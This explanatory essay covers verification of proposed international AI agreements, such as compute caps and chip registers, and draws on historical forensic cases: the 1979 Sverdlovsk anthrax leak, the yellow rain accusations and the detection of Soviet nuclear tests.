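# Forensic investigation of concealed incidents and the verification of AI agreements

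## What an AI agreement would forbid and what an investigator would look for

Verification is how the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. Much of it is routine, such as exchanging inventories, counting missiles and looking at satellite pictures. Forensic investigation begins when someone suspects a breach or a concealed accident. Investigators start from traces, which are any physical, biological, documentary or digital effects of an act that people can observe afterwards. They use these traces to attempt a reconstruction, which is an account of what happened, where and when it happened, and who caused it.

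Outsiders have investigated nuclear tests, radioactive releases and germ-weapons work that governments hid or denied. Whether they could do the same for artificial intelligence is a newer question. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared nuclear arms control with AI verification and concluded that, with extensive preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking limits on AI would be no greater than those nuclear arms control had managed. States would need ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that was already running and had the legal powers to close its gaps quickly.

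### Models, chips and units

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers called weights. A training run produces or changes the weights. Computers feed the model text or other data, or set it tasks, and adjust the weights in small steps to improve its outputs. Inference is running the trained model to get outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. Deployment is putting the model to use, whether with the public or inside an army. Because the weights are stored in a file, anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without having trained it.

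Training and inference use much the same chips, so someone who finds a building full of AI chips does not yet know their workload, the job they are running.

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, one arithmetic step on real numbers. Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP, and 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion operations. H100-equivalents measure how fast a stock of chips can work. One H100-equivalent is the speed of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Multiplying the chips' speed by the time they run gives the size of the training run, just as multiplying litres per minute by minutes gives litres.

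### What the proposals would limit

Proposed AI agreements would mostly restrict large training runs, unregistered clusters of chips, or certain deployments. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), an early draft, proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development using principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a more detailed treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The institute's researchers regard superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, as a threat to human survival.

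The draft treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to disclose its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP, then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be capped at 10^23 FLOP. Developers already exceed these limits. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

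The rule on chips covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a cluster would have to be in a declared site, a facility that its owner has reported under the agreement. States would have 120 days to gather these clusters and register their locations, quantities and serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

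The number 16 follows from the training limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s running at realistic but optimistic efficiency would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so cheating below the registration threshold would be slow. The table extends that arithmetic to larger clusters, on the generous assumption that they lose no efficiency, and adds the draft's rough estimate of how hard each size would be to find.

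| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Finding the chips, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Likely to be relatively easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

An investigator would have the most to do on the cases in the middle of the table. A few hundred hidden chips could exceed the agreement's limit in about a month, and outsiders might not notice them.

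A fixed threshold also becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, developers need about two-thirds fewer operations each year to reach the same capability, so after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 27 times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and lets a technical body revise the thresholds.

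An agreement could also limit deployment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule that a developer may release a powerful model widely only after tests of how much it would help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. Other possible limits are bans on AI in nuclear systems or in military research. Limits on deployment are hard to check because a copied model can run anywhere that has the chips for it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that monitoring inference requires knowing about every copy.

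### No such agreement is in force

As of early December 2026, no international agreement limits the size of training runs or requires states to register AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes as the first binding international treaty on AI, contains neither measure. According to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the convention excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet available for general use.

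The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have agreed on much less. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is a limit on deployment, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism, and Trump used the same summit to oppose global regulation that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety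 Coordination*, 2026).

Some governments and AI company employees have called for more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced models and possibly an international oversight body. The United States and China were not among them (The Hague Insider, 2026, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*). In the summer, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

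Nobody has investigated a breach of a treaty limiting AI training. Knowledge of the traces that secret AI work leaves comes from draft rules, from experiments and from incidents that no treaty covered.

### From outside, with access, through hardware

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods of detecting unauthorised training runs or data centres according to the cooperation each requires.

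Five methods need little or no cooperation from the suspect: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Wasil and colleagues call all five "national technical means". In arms control the term usually means only a state's own instruments for watching another from outside, such as satellites and seismometers, and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues uses it roughly that way. A violator might try to evade these methods by putting the data centre underground, pumping its heat into a lake, siting it inside a power plant, or buying through shell companies.

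Inspections need the host's consent. Inspectors could visit data centres to check chips against the declared inventory, chip factories to estimate output, and AI developers to read code and interview staff. They would see far more than a satellite does, but only at places they know about and can enter. The host could doctor its logs or move the work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer.

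The remaining methods rely on the chips themselves to report their location or signal a forbidden use. Nvidia graphics cards whose firmware and drivers could detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum are a modest precedent. Manufacturers would have to build such features in, and the chips already in circulation lack them. A capable state might also alter the firmware or fake a chip's location.

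Scher and Thiergart would put the main effort into tracking chips from the factory onwards and less into searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Most of the methods in their survey still need years of development.

### Monitoring and investigation

The same instruments can serve two different purposes. One is routine monitoring, which checks every party continuously on a fixed question. Examples include the 90-day register in the treaty draft, periodic inspections, and inspectors stationed permanently at a site. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes something similar for companies, which would regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers. Independent auditors would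 check the figures.

An investigation starts from a suspicion about one party. The event may be over, some traces may be gone, and the people who know most may be trying to mislead investigators. The typical tool for an investigation is the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site, demanded by another party. Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. In their draft agreement, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, approves these inspections.

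Baker and colleagues divide verification into confirming that declared uses of computing are what their owners claim, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. An investigator can compare the owner's records with the physical evidence at a declared site, but someone has to find an undeclared site first. The owner may also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation others may presume a violation from such a refusal, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach.

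### Four questions

An accusation that holds up has to answer four questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for the next.

Investigators would need to establish whether anything happened at all, since a jump in a district's electricity use could come from a hidden cluster or a new smelter. They would also need to establish what happened. If the building does hold AI chips, they may be training a model, serving customers with an old one, or running weather simulations. Investigators would then need to find out who did it, because a company may have acted without its government's knowledge. A suspicious model may come from stolen weights or from distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so investigators would also need to establish its provenance, meaning which earlier model or data it came from.

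Whether a training run broke the agreement depends on the wording as well as the facts. Under the draft, a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would be legal if the inspectors had approved it and one of 1.1 × 10^24 would not, but few outside measurements could tell the two apart. The draft also allows exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues make the investigator's task easier by holding a state responsible for every organisation in its jurisdiction, and by presuming that unauthorised development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

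In real disputes, the parties often agree on some facts and disagree about others. After the 1979 deaths at Sverdlovsk, for example, Soviet and American officials agreed that the disease was anthrax but disagreed about its source.

### What one alarm is worth

Traces rarely prove anything outright, so it helps to have a measure of their strength. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a trace is if the accusation is true than if it is false:

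likelihood ratio = P(trace, if there was a violation) ÷ P(trace, if there was none)

A ratio of 1 means the trace is worthless as evidence. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, takes a simple form when one writes the belief as odds:

odds after the trace = odds before the trace × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators think there is a 1% chance that a certain site is hiding a prohibited training run. Their sensors raise an alarm at 80% of sites that have such a run and at 5% of sites that don't, where the alarms are false positives. If the sensors raise an alarm at this site, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so the odds of a violation rise from 1:99 to 16:99. The probability of a violation is then 16 ÷ 115, or about 14%.

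Counting sites gives the same answer. Among 10,000 such sites, the 100 in violation set off 80 alarms and the 9,900 compliant ones set off 495, so only 80 of the 575 alarms come from violations.

Even if sensors caught every violation, the probability that an alarm was real would rise only to about 17%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 62%. An investigator with one alarm therefore gains most by ruling out innocent explanations or by finding other, independent signals, whose likelihood ratios can be multiplied by that of the first.

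The ratio also depends on the question. A data centre may be a hundred times more likely than an ordinary warehouse to give off heat from its roof, but about equally likely to do so whether its chips are used for training or inference. The heat would then be strong evidence that the building contains chips, but it would not help an investigator tell which of the two they are used for.

Rivals will also start with different estimates of how likely cheating is, so they can reason correctly from the same alarm and reach different conclusions. A government that put the chance at 20% before the alarm would put it at 80% afterward, while one that began at 1% would put it at 14%.

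## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk (now Ekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials blamed spores that had escaped into the air from a military laboratory in the city. If the Americans were right, the laboratory's work might have violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons but allows work on vaccines.

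Anthrax is mainly a disease of sheep, cattle and other grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it forms spores that can survive in soil for decades. People usually catch it through the skin from infected animals, and less often by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. The bacterium is the same whichever way people catch it, so investigators could not settle the dispute just by finding it in the victims and had to work out how they had been infected.

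### The meat account and its reception

Western newspapers reported the epidemic early in 1980, and Soviet journals published articles later that year attributing it to sick livestock and contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long worked on the control of biological weapons, heard the full Soviet account in August 1986. He spent three days in Moscow with four physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the outbreak.

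Meselson (1986), in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak*, recorded what the physicians told him. They said that after a wet summer had left fodder short, private livestock owners were able to buy a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste and grain. A plant at Aramil, south-east of the city, failed to sterilise it properly. One 29-ton lot sold out between 25 and 29 March 1979. Animals that ate it developed anthrax, and their owners sold the meat privately in southern Sverdlovsk. The physicians counted 96 human cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases.

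The tainted-meat explanation was plausible. The region had recorded 156 anthrax outbreaks among animals between 1949 and 1978, and the physicians said they had found the same strain in the feed, the meat and the victims. They gave Meselson original copies of the 1979 public warnings against uninspected meat and showed him autopsy photographs of bleeding intestines. They said the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged in every case.

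In 1988 two of the physicians presented their account to private and government specialists in the United States. Meselson and three of his later collaborators thought it was plausible but lacked enough evidence from autopsies and the pattern of cases. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues acknowledged this in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), which refuted the account.

The timing of the deaths was a problem for the American account of an airborne release. Meselson, who had worked on the question with the CIA, recalled in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* (2019) that textbooks gave inhaled anthrax an incubation period of about four to seven days. But secret sources showed that people in Sverdlovsk had kept dying for six weeks. That fit bad meat, which can infect people for as long as they keep eating it, better than a cloud of spores,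 which passes quickly. The CIA graded such conclusions as possible, probable or confirmed, and its working group called an airborne release probable. By 1986 the US Defense Department was stating it as a conclusion.

Neither side could settle the matter without going to the city, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect. Meselson had been asking for permission to visit since 1983. One senior Soviet official agreed and then backed out, citing the tension after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Later the health minister sent word that an aide had looked around Sverdlovsk and found no remaining evidence. Meselson has since argued that a right to demand challenge inspections is worth having even if nobody uses it, because officials planning a breach would have to consider the risk of being caught.

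### The opening of 1992

In 1990 Russian newspapers began printing interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the meat story. In late 1991 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979 and was now Russia's president, told his adviser on ecology and health to find out what had happened. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause, but he gave no details. A member of parliament from the city had also asked whether the victims' families were entitled to higher pensions, which the government could not pay without a list of the dead.

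Meselson got his invitation partly by luck. A Russian house guest was a friend of Yeltsin's adviser, and a physicist from Sverdlovsk was visiting an American colleague on the day Meselson called him. The team reached the city in June 1992, 13 years after the deaths and after the Soviet Union had dissolved. It included a sociologist, a veterinarian, a pathologist and a Russian-speaking virologist.

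Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had the best physical evidence. They had taken part in the 1979 autopsies and still had notes and preserved tissue from 42 victims. They re-examined this material with the American pathologist David Walker and with Olga Yampolskaya, one of the physicians who had met Meselson in Moscow in 1986.

The four pathologists published their findings in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993). All 42 victims had bleeding lymph nodes in the chest, but only nine had inflamed nodes around the intestines. When someone inhales spores, cells carry them from the lungs to the lymph nodes in the chest, where the bacteria multiply. Undamaged lungs are therefore weak evidence against inhalation. Thirty-nine of the victims did have bleeding in the gut, but the pathologists attributed it to bacteria arriving through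 the blood. Meselson's notes from 1986 show that the Soviet photographs had also included blackened nodes around the lungs.

The pathologists lacked a comparison group. Meselson (1993) noted in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* that nobody had published a similar series of autopsies on people known to have caught anthrax from food. The autopsies also could not show where the spores had come from.

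### From a list of names to a line on a map

Local medical officials told Meselson and colleagues that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. The team rebuilt the case list from what remained, starting with the government's compensation list of 68 dead, which officials had compiled from the KGB's own records. In the part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, 61 grave markers matched the list. The team also checked it against the notes on 42 autopsies and hospital lists of about 110 patients whom doctors had screened. Of the 48 people marked as dead on those hospital lists, 46 were also on the compensation list, so the compensation list probably missed few victims. The team dropped three names because the preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man from the autopsies. The final case list had 66 dead and 11 survivors.

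The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin then directed home interviews about 43 of the dead and 9 survivors. The interviewers asked where each patient had worked, and whether by day or by night. If meat from private sellers had caused the outbreak, the patients' whereabouts should have formed no particular pattern, whereas a cloud of spores would have struck people who were in its path at one particular time.

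The team knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, lived and worked. Most lived and worked in the south of the city. Nine neither lived nor worked there, but five of them had attended classes for military reservists in the first week of April at Compound 32, an army base in the affected area. Relatives and friends, one of whom produced a diary, said the classes began at 8.30 on Monday 2 April. The reservists went home each evening, so they probably caught the disease in the daytime that week.

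The team therefore mapped all 66 patients by where they had probably been in the daytime. Fifty-seven were in a narrow zone about 4 km long, from the military microbiology laboratory, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the zone, and the team plotted them at their homes instead, bringing the total to 60. That choice slightly favoured the hypothesis, but 57 out of 66 is already a striking concentration. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them into the zone, such as driving a truck.

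The team also found records of anthrax among livestock in six villages farther out, all on the extension of the zone. The most distant was Abramovo, 50 km from Compound 19, where seven sheep and a cow died or had to be slaughtered between 5 and 10 April. The villagers had no anthrax. Together, the human and animal cases lay along a compass bearing of 330°, give or take 10°.

The investigators did not need Soviet cooperation to find out the wind direction, because an American archive in Colorado held the weather reports that the city's airport had made every three hours in 1979. Between the reservists' arrival on 2 April and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along the line only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of reports showed wind from that direction. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores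 had escaped from Compound 19 during the day on Monday 2 April.

### What meat could not explain

Contaminated meat could account for sick animals, skin infections and deaths spread over weeks, but not for where the cases occurred. When patients were mapped by where they spent the day, they fell into a narrow strip, and reservists from other districts fell ill after a few days at a base in that strip. The strip lined up with villages up to 50 km away and with the wind on one particular day. The physicians had also told Meselson in 1986 that no two cases occurred in the same household, which would be odd if people had caught the disease from family meals.

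The order of events also fits poorly with the Soviet account, which implies that animals fell ill before people. The first livestock deaths with a documented anthrax diagnosis came on 5 April, a day after the first recorded human illness. Some documents do mention a sheep slaughtered on 28 March and another that died on 3 April. If the sheep slaughtered on 28 March had anthrax, the airborne release cannot have caused it, but isolated cases are not surprising in a region where the disease is endemic.

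Once investigators knew the date of the release, they could calculate incubation periods for the fatal cases. The longest was 43 days, and the most common was 9 to 10. These were longer than the periods given in textbooks, but those were based on very few human cases. In experiments on monkeys, spores had survived in the lungs for many weeks, and some animals had fallen ill about 90 days after exposure.

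A 1992 Russian newspaper article had raised another objection, that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused many more cases close to the compound than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a plume spreads. Between 0.3 and 3 km downwind, the dose at the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40, but the cloud widens and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of 4. Meselson's team did no interviews inside Compound 19, so its evidence was thinnest nearest the source. The team also could not explain why nobody under 24 was among the cases.

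### The amount, the cause and the purpose

The same model gave an estimate of how many spores had escaped. About 2% of the workers in a pipe workshop 2.8 km downwind had developed anthrax. Estimating how many spores they inhaled requires knowing how lethal a low dose is, and scientists have only animal data and guesswork for that. Under one set of assumptions, which includes large differences in susceptibility between people, nine spores are enough to kill 2% of those exposed, and the source released about 4 billion spores. If everyone is equally susceptible and the lethal dose is higher, the release was 150 times larger. The estimates therefore range from a few milligrams to nearly a gram.

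The explanation of how the spores got out still rests on testimony. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, repeat an account from local sources that maintenance work had compromised the air filters at a plant producing spores. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review published in January 2026, staff removed a clogged filter and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours. One Russian version puts the leak in the evening or night of 2–3 April. That timing is hard to reconcile with the cases, because the infected reservists had gone home by then and the wind had stopped blowing steadily along the line of victims.

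The death toll is also uncertain. The 2026 review mentions witness accounts of about 105 deaths and an article's claim of as many as a thousand, while *The sepsis model*, a medical review from 2013, cites an estimate of 100 deaths among about 250 cases. The 66 deaths in the 1994 study are those the team could document.

Officers at Compound 19 said that they knew of no leak and that in 1979 they had been developing an improved vaccine, which the convention allows. Two Russian generals, one of them the head of Yeltsin's own committee on biological and chemical disarmament, still doubted that the laboratory was the source even after Yeltsin's statement. The committee promised its own investigation but had published nothing when the 1994 study appeared. Outside Russia, the map largely settled the question of the source. The map could not show whether the work at the compound had been legal,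 and Meselson and colleagues wrote that this was still unknown.

### DNA from the autopsies

Later researchers were able to examine the bacterium in tissue that the pathologists had kept. *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (1998) looked at one variable stretch of its DNA, which comes in five known types. Any single strain has only one type, but the samples contained at least four.

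The finding of several strains contradicted what the Soviet physicians had said in 1986, that feed, meat and victims all carried the same strain. They had relied on the appearance of the bacteria's outer capsule and on tests in mice, both much cruder methods than DNA analysis. Several strains would be surprising if the source was one infected flock, and less so if it was a laboratory with a collection. But the Aramil feed supposedly contained waste from many carcasses, so a mixture does not rule out the feed as the source. A mixture also does not show the laboratory's purpose, since researchers working on vaccines keep several strains too.

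Reading the whole genome took much longer, because the preservative had broken the DNA into short pieces. Sahl and colleagues sequenced DNA from samples taken from two victims. Only 1.2% of it came from the bacterium, but that covered 99% of a reference genome. The strain closely resembled natural ones, and its nearest relatives were two strains used in vaccines. The researchers searched the genome and found no mutations that confer antibiotic resistance, none of the genes that Soviet scientists are known to have inserted into anthrax in other work, and none of the usual remnants of genetic engineering.

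Sequencing also found no mixture of strains in these two victims. However, the 1998 analysis had not found one in them either, and the other samples held too little DNA to sequence, so the new result does not contradict the 1998 finding of mixed strains in other victims.

One would expect an unaltered strain from either a sick sheep or a weapons programme that had picked a virulent natural strain and changed it as little as possible, since anthrax tends to lose virulence when grown repeatedly in the laboratory. Sahl and colleagues favoured the weapons explanation, but they relied on histories of the Soviet programme and the memoir of Ken Alibek, who had helped run it. The genome alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two explanations, though it is evidence against the victims having died of an engineered strain.

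### Yellow rain

During the dispute over Sverdlovsk, the US government made another accusation under the same convention, but this one was later discredited. On 13 September 1981 the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare by Soviet-backed forces in South-East Asia. Many Hmong in Laos had fought alongside the CIA, and Hmong refugees described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain. Soldiers in Cambodia told similar stories. Two official reports in 1982 listed about 400 attacks and named the poison as trichothecenes, toxins that moulds produce naturally.

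*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) established from declassified documents that the physical evidence at the time of Haig's speech was one laboratory's analysis of a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Army intelligence staff had thought it "ill-advised" to publish without confirmation. The sample came from an area where soldiers had fallen ill after drinking the water, and nobody there had seen an aircraft spraying. An American embassy doctor who examined the patients suggested malaria, other natural diseases or battle fatigue.

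Refugees handed in many samples of the yellow substance, usually as spots a few millimetres across on leaves or bark. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, put one under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Government laboratories in several countries, including the US Army's, then found the same in every sample they examined, at least 100 in all.

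American officials replied that the Soviets had added the pollen deliberately, so that people would inhale the dried poison as dust and retain it in their lungs. One Army analyst called it a "very clever mixture". But the dried spots did not disperse as dust. The pollen came from plants common in South-East Asia, and its composition differed from spot to spot, even on the same leaf. The grains were also empty husks, as they are after a bee has digested them.

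Thomas Seeley, a bee specialist at Yale, suggested that the spots were bee droppings. At first nobody knew whether Asian honeybees produced enough droppings at once to look like rain. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague stood under such a shower in Thailand. The bees flew too high to see easily, and in several minutes they left hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. Villagers in eastern China had also mistaken bee droppings for poison from aircraft in 1976, and scientists from Nanjing had identified the droppings with a microscope.

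The remaining evidence was the testimony and the toxin analyses. According to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008), early interviewers spoke only to refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, and asked them leading questions. From late 1983, a joint team from the State and Defense departments re-interviewed witnesses and questioned their neighbours. One man who had claimed to see an attack "with his own eyes" now said that others had told him about it. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks were said to have happened said he had never seen one. Army medical intelligence argued that the attacks had largely stopped before these more careful interviews began, but the resistance leader's account covered the earlier years too.

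Almost all the positive toxin results came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which had handled large amounts of the same toxins and so risked contaminating its samples. The US Army's laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British, Swedish and French government laboratories found none either. Army medical intelligence replied that the toxins had decomposed before the other laboratories tested for them. Meselson and Robinson answered that the pure toxins are stable in storage. In the body the toxins disappear within hours or days, yet the Minnesota laboratory had reported them in blood and urine that refugees gave weeks after the alleged attacks.

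The most telling results came from people who had not been attacked. The Minnesota laboratory reported trichothecenes in nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims, and American officials said that all the comparison samples were clean. But an internal Army report of 1987 listed positive results for 24 of the 146 people in the comparison group, or 16%. At those rates, a positive test had a likelihood ratio of only about 2.4, which would have raised the probability that someone had been attacked from 10% to 21%.

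Meselson was a leading critic of the yellow rain accusation, and he and his collaborators wrote much of its history. But the most damaging findings came from British and US government laboratories and from a US government team in Thailand. In November 1985 that team reported that the information on yellow rain in Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The US government never acknowledged this publicly, and outsiders learned of it only from declassified telegrams. The president's 1987 report on Soviet compliance with arms treaties repeated the accusation, and Meselson and Robinson wrote in 2008 that the United States had not withdrawn it.

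## Underground nuclear tests: seismic waves and radioactive gas

At Sverdlovsk, investigators could not reach most of the evidence until the Soviet Union had dissolved. Nuclear explosions, by contrast, leave traces that other countries can detect without access to the site. An explosion in the open air releases radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders, and an underground one shakes the ground strongly enough for instruments thousands of kilometres away to record it.

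### The first Soviet test

The Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska exposed a paper filter to the air at 18,000 feet for three hours. Technicians measured the filter's radioactivity at 85 counts a minute, and the Air Force treated anything above 50 as an alert.

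The alert was the system's 112th, and the previous 111 had natural causes, such as earthquakes, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the case. On that record, the new alert probably had a natural cause too, and the CIA thought a Soviet bomb unlikely before 1953. But a second filter from the same plane gave 153 counts a minute, and the Air Force sent up more planes. Northrup and Rock, who described the episode in the CIA's classified journal in 1966, report that 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples in two weeks, and that 167 of the samples gave over 1,000 counts a minute.

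The company Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed filters separately. Both found fission products, the lighter atoms that form when uranium or plutonium atoms split. Each kind decays at its own known rate, so the analysts could tell from the proportions that the products were less than a month old. Meteorologists traced the air masses backwards and also dated the explosion to the last days of August.

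The main rival explanation was an accident at a nuclear reactor, since reactors also produce fission products. A panel led by Vannevar Bush, the wartime head of American military research, considered the alternatives and concluded that a bomb was by far the most likely source. Better evidence came from rainwater that the US Navy had been collecting in Alaska and Washington to look for debris. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) later made this work public. Chemists extracted plutonium from the Alaskan water, and its mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) indicated an explosion rather than a reactor.

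President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. Soviet leaders had not known that the United States could detect a nuclear test. They neither admitted to the test nor denied having the bomb, and tried to give the impression that they had had it since 1947. American analysts later re-examined recordings from acoustic stations and found two weak signals they had missed. They used these to determine the place and time of the test and to estimate its yield at about 20 kilotons, the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT.

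### Three inspections or seven

Underground explosions trap most of their debris, so policing a ban on them depends mainly on seismology. In the summer of 1958, Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva to work out what a monitoring network could do. The scientists concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to 5 kilotons, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). That left many earthquakes that nobody could positively identify as earthquakes. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* estimated that these could lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year, even counting only events of 5 kilotons or more.

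American negotiators started with a quota of 20 inspections a year, intended to cover a fifth of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. If inspectors chose events at random, a government that tested once would face a 20% chance of a visit to the site. A government that tested five times would face a 67% chance of a visit to at least one of the sites. The Americans later lowered the quota to between eight and ten, and in February 1963 to seven. The Soviet Union offered three inspections in 1960, none from November 1961, and two or three again by the end of 1962.

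Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that the scientists who wanted inspections were trying to bring in spies. His suspicion had some basis, since President Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev also wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

Some American officials tried to use the geography of earthquakes to get around the impasse. Jerome Wiesner, in a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, told President Kennedy that 73% of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections a year for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone. He thought this would deter cheating about as well as a single quota of five.

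The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The treaty they signed with Britain on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground testing legal. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article on verifying limits on AI, argues that neither of the proposed numbers, three and seven, came from a seismologist. Each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. During the talks, new American data also suggested that the Geneva experts had been too optimistic about telling tests from earthquakes, but those data later turned out to be misleading.

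### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Earthquakes and explosions send out several kinds of wave. P waves push and pull the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S waves shake it from side to side and move at about 60% of that speed. P and S waves pass through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along the top. Seismologists can work out where and when the waves began by comparing arrival times at several stations.

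They then identify the source largely by elimination. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a chapter of a 1988 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, sets out the main methods:

- **Location.** If an event happened under the sea and underwater microphones picked up no explosion, it was an earthquake. This disposed of about two-thirds of Soviet earthquakes, most of them off the Pacific coast.
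- **Depth.** The deepest nuclear explosions up to 1988 were about 2.5 km down, and hardly anyone has drilled below 10 km, whereas many earthquakes start much deeper. Some waves first go up, bounce off the surface and then follow the direct P wave, and the delay between the two gives the depth. Because the estimate can be several kilometres out, analysts call an event an earthquake on depth alone only if it was below 15 km.
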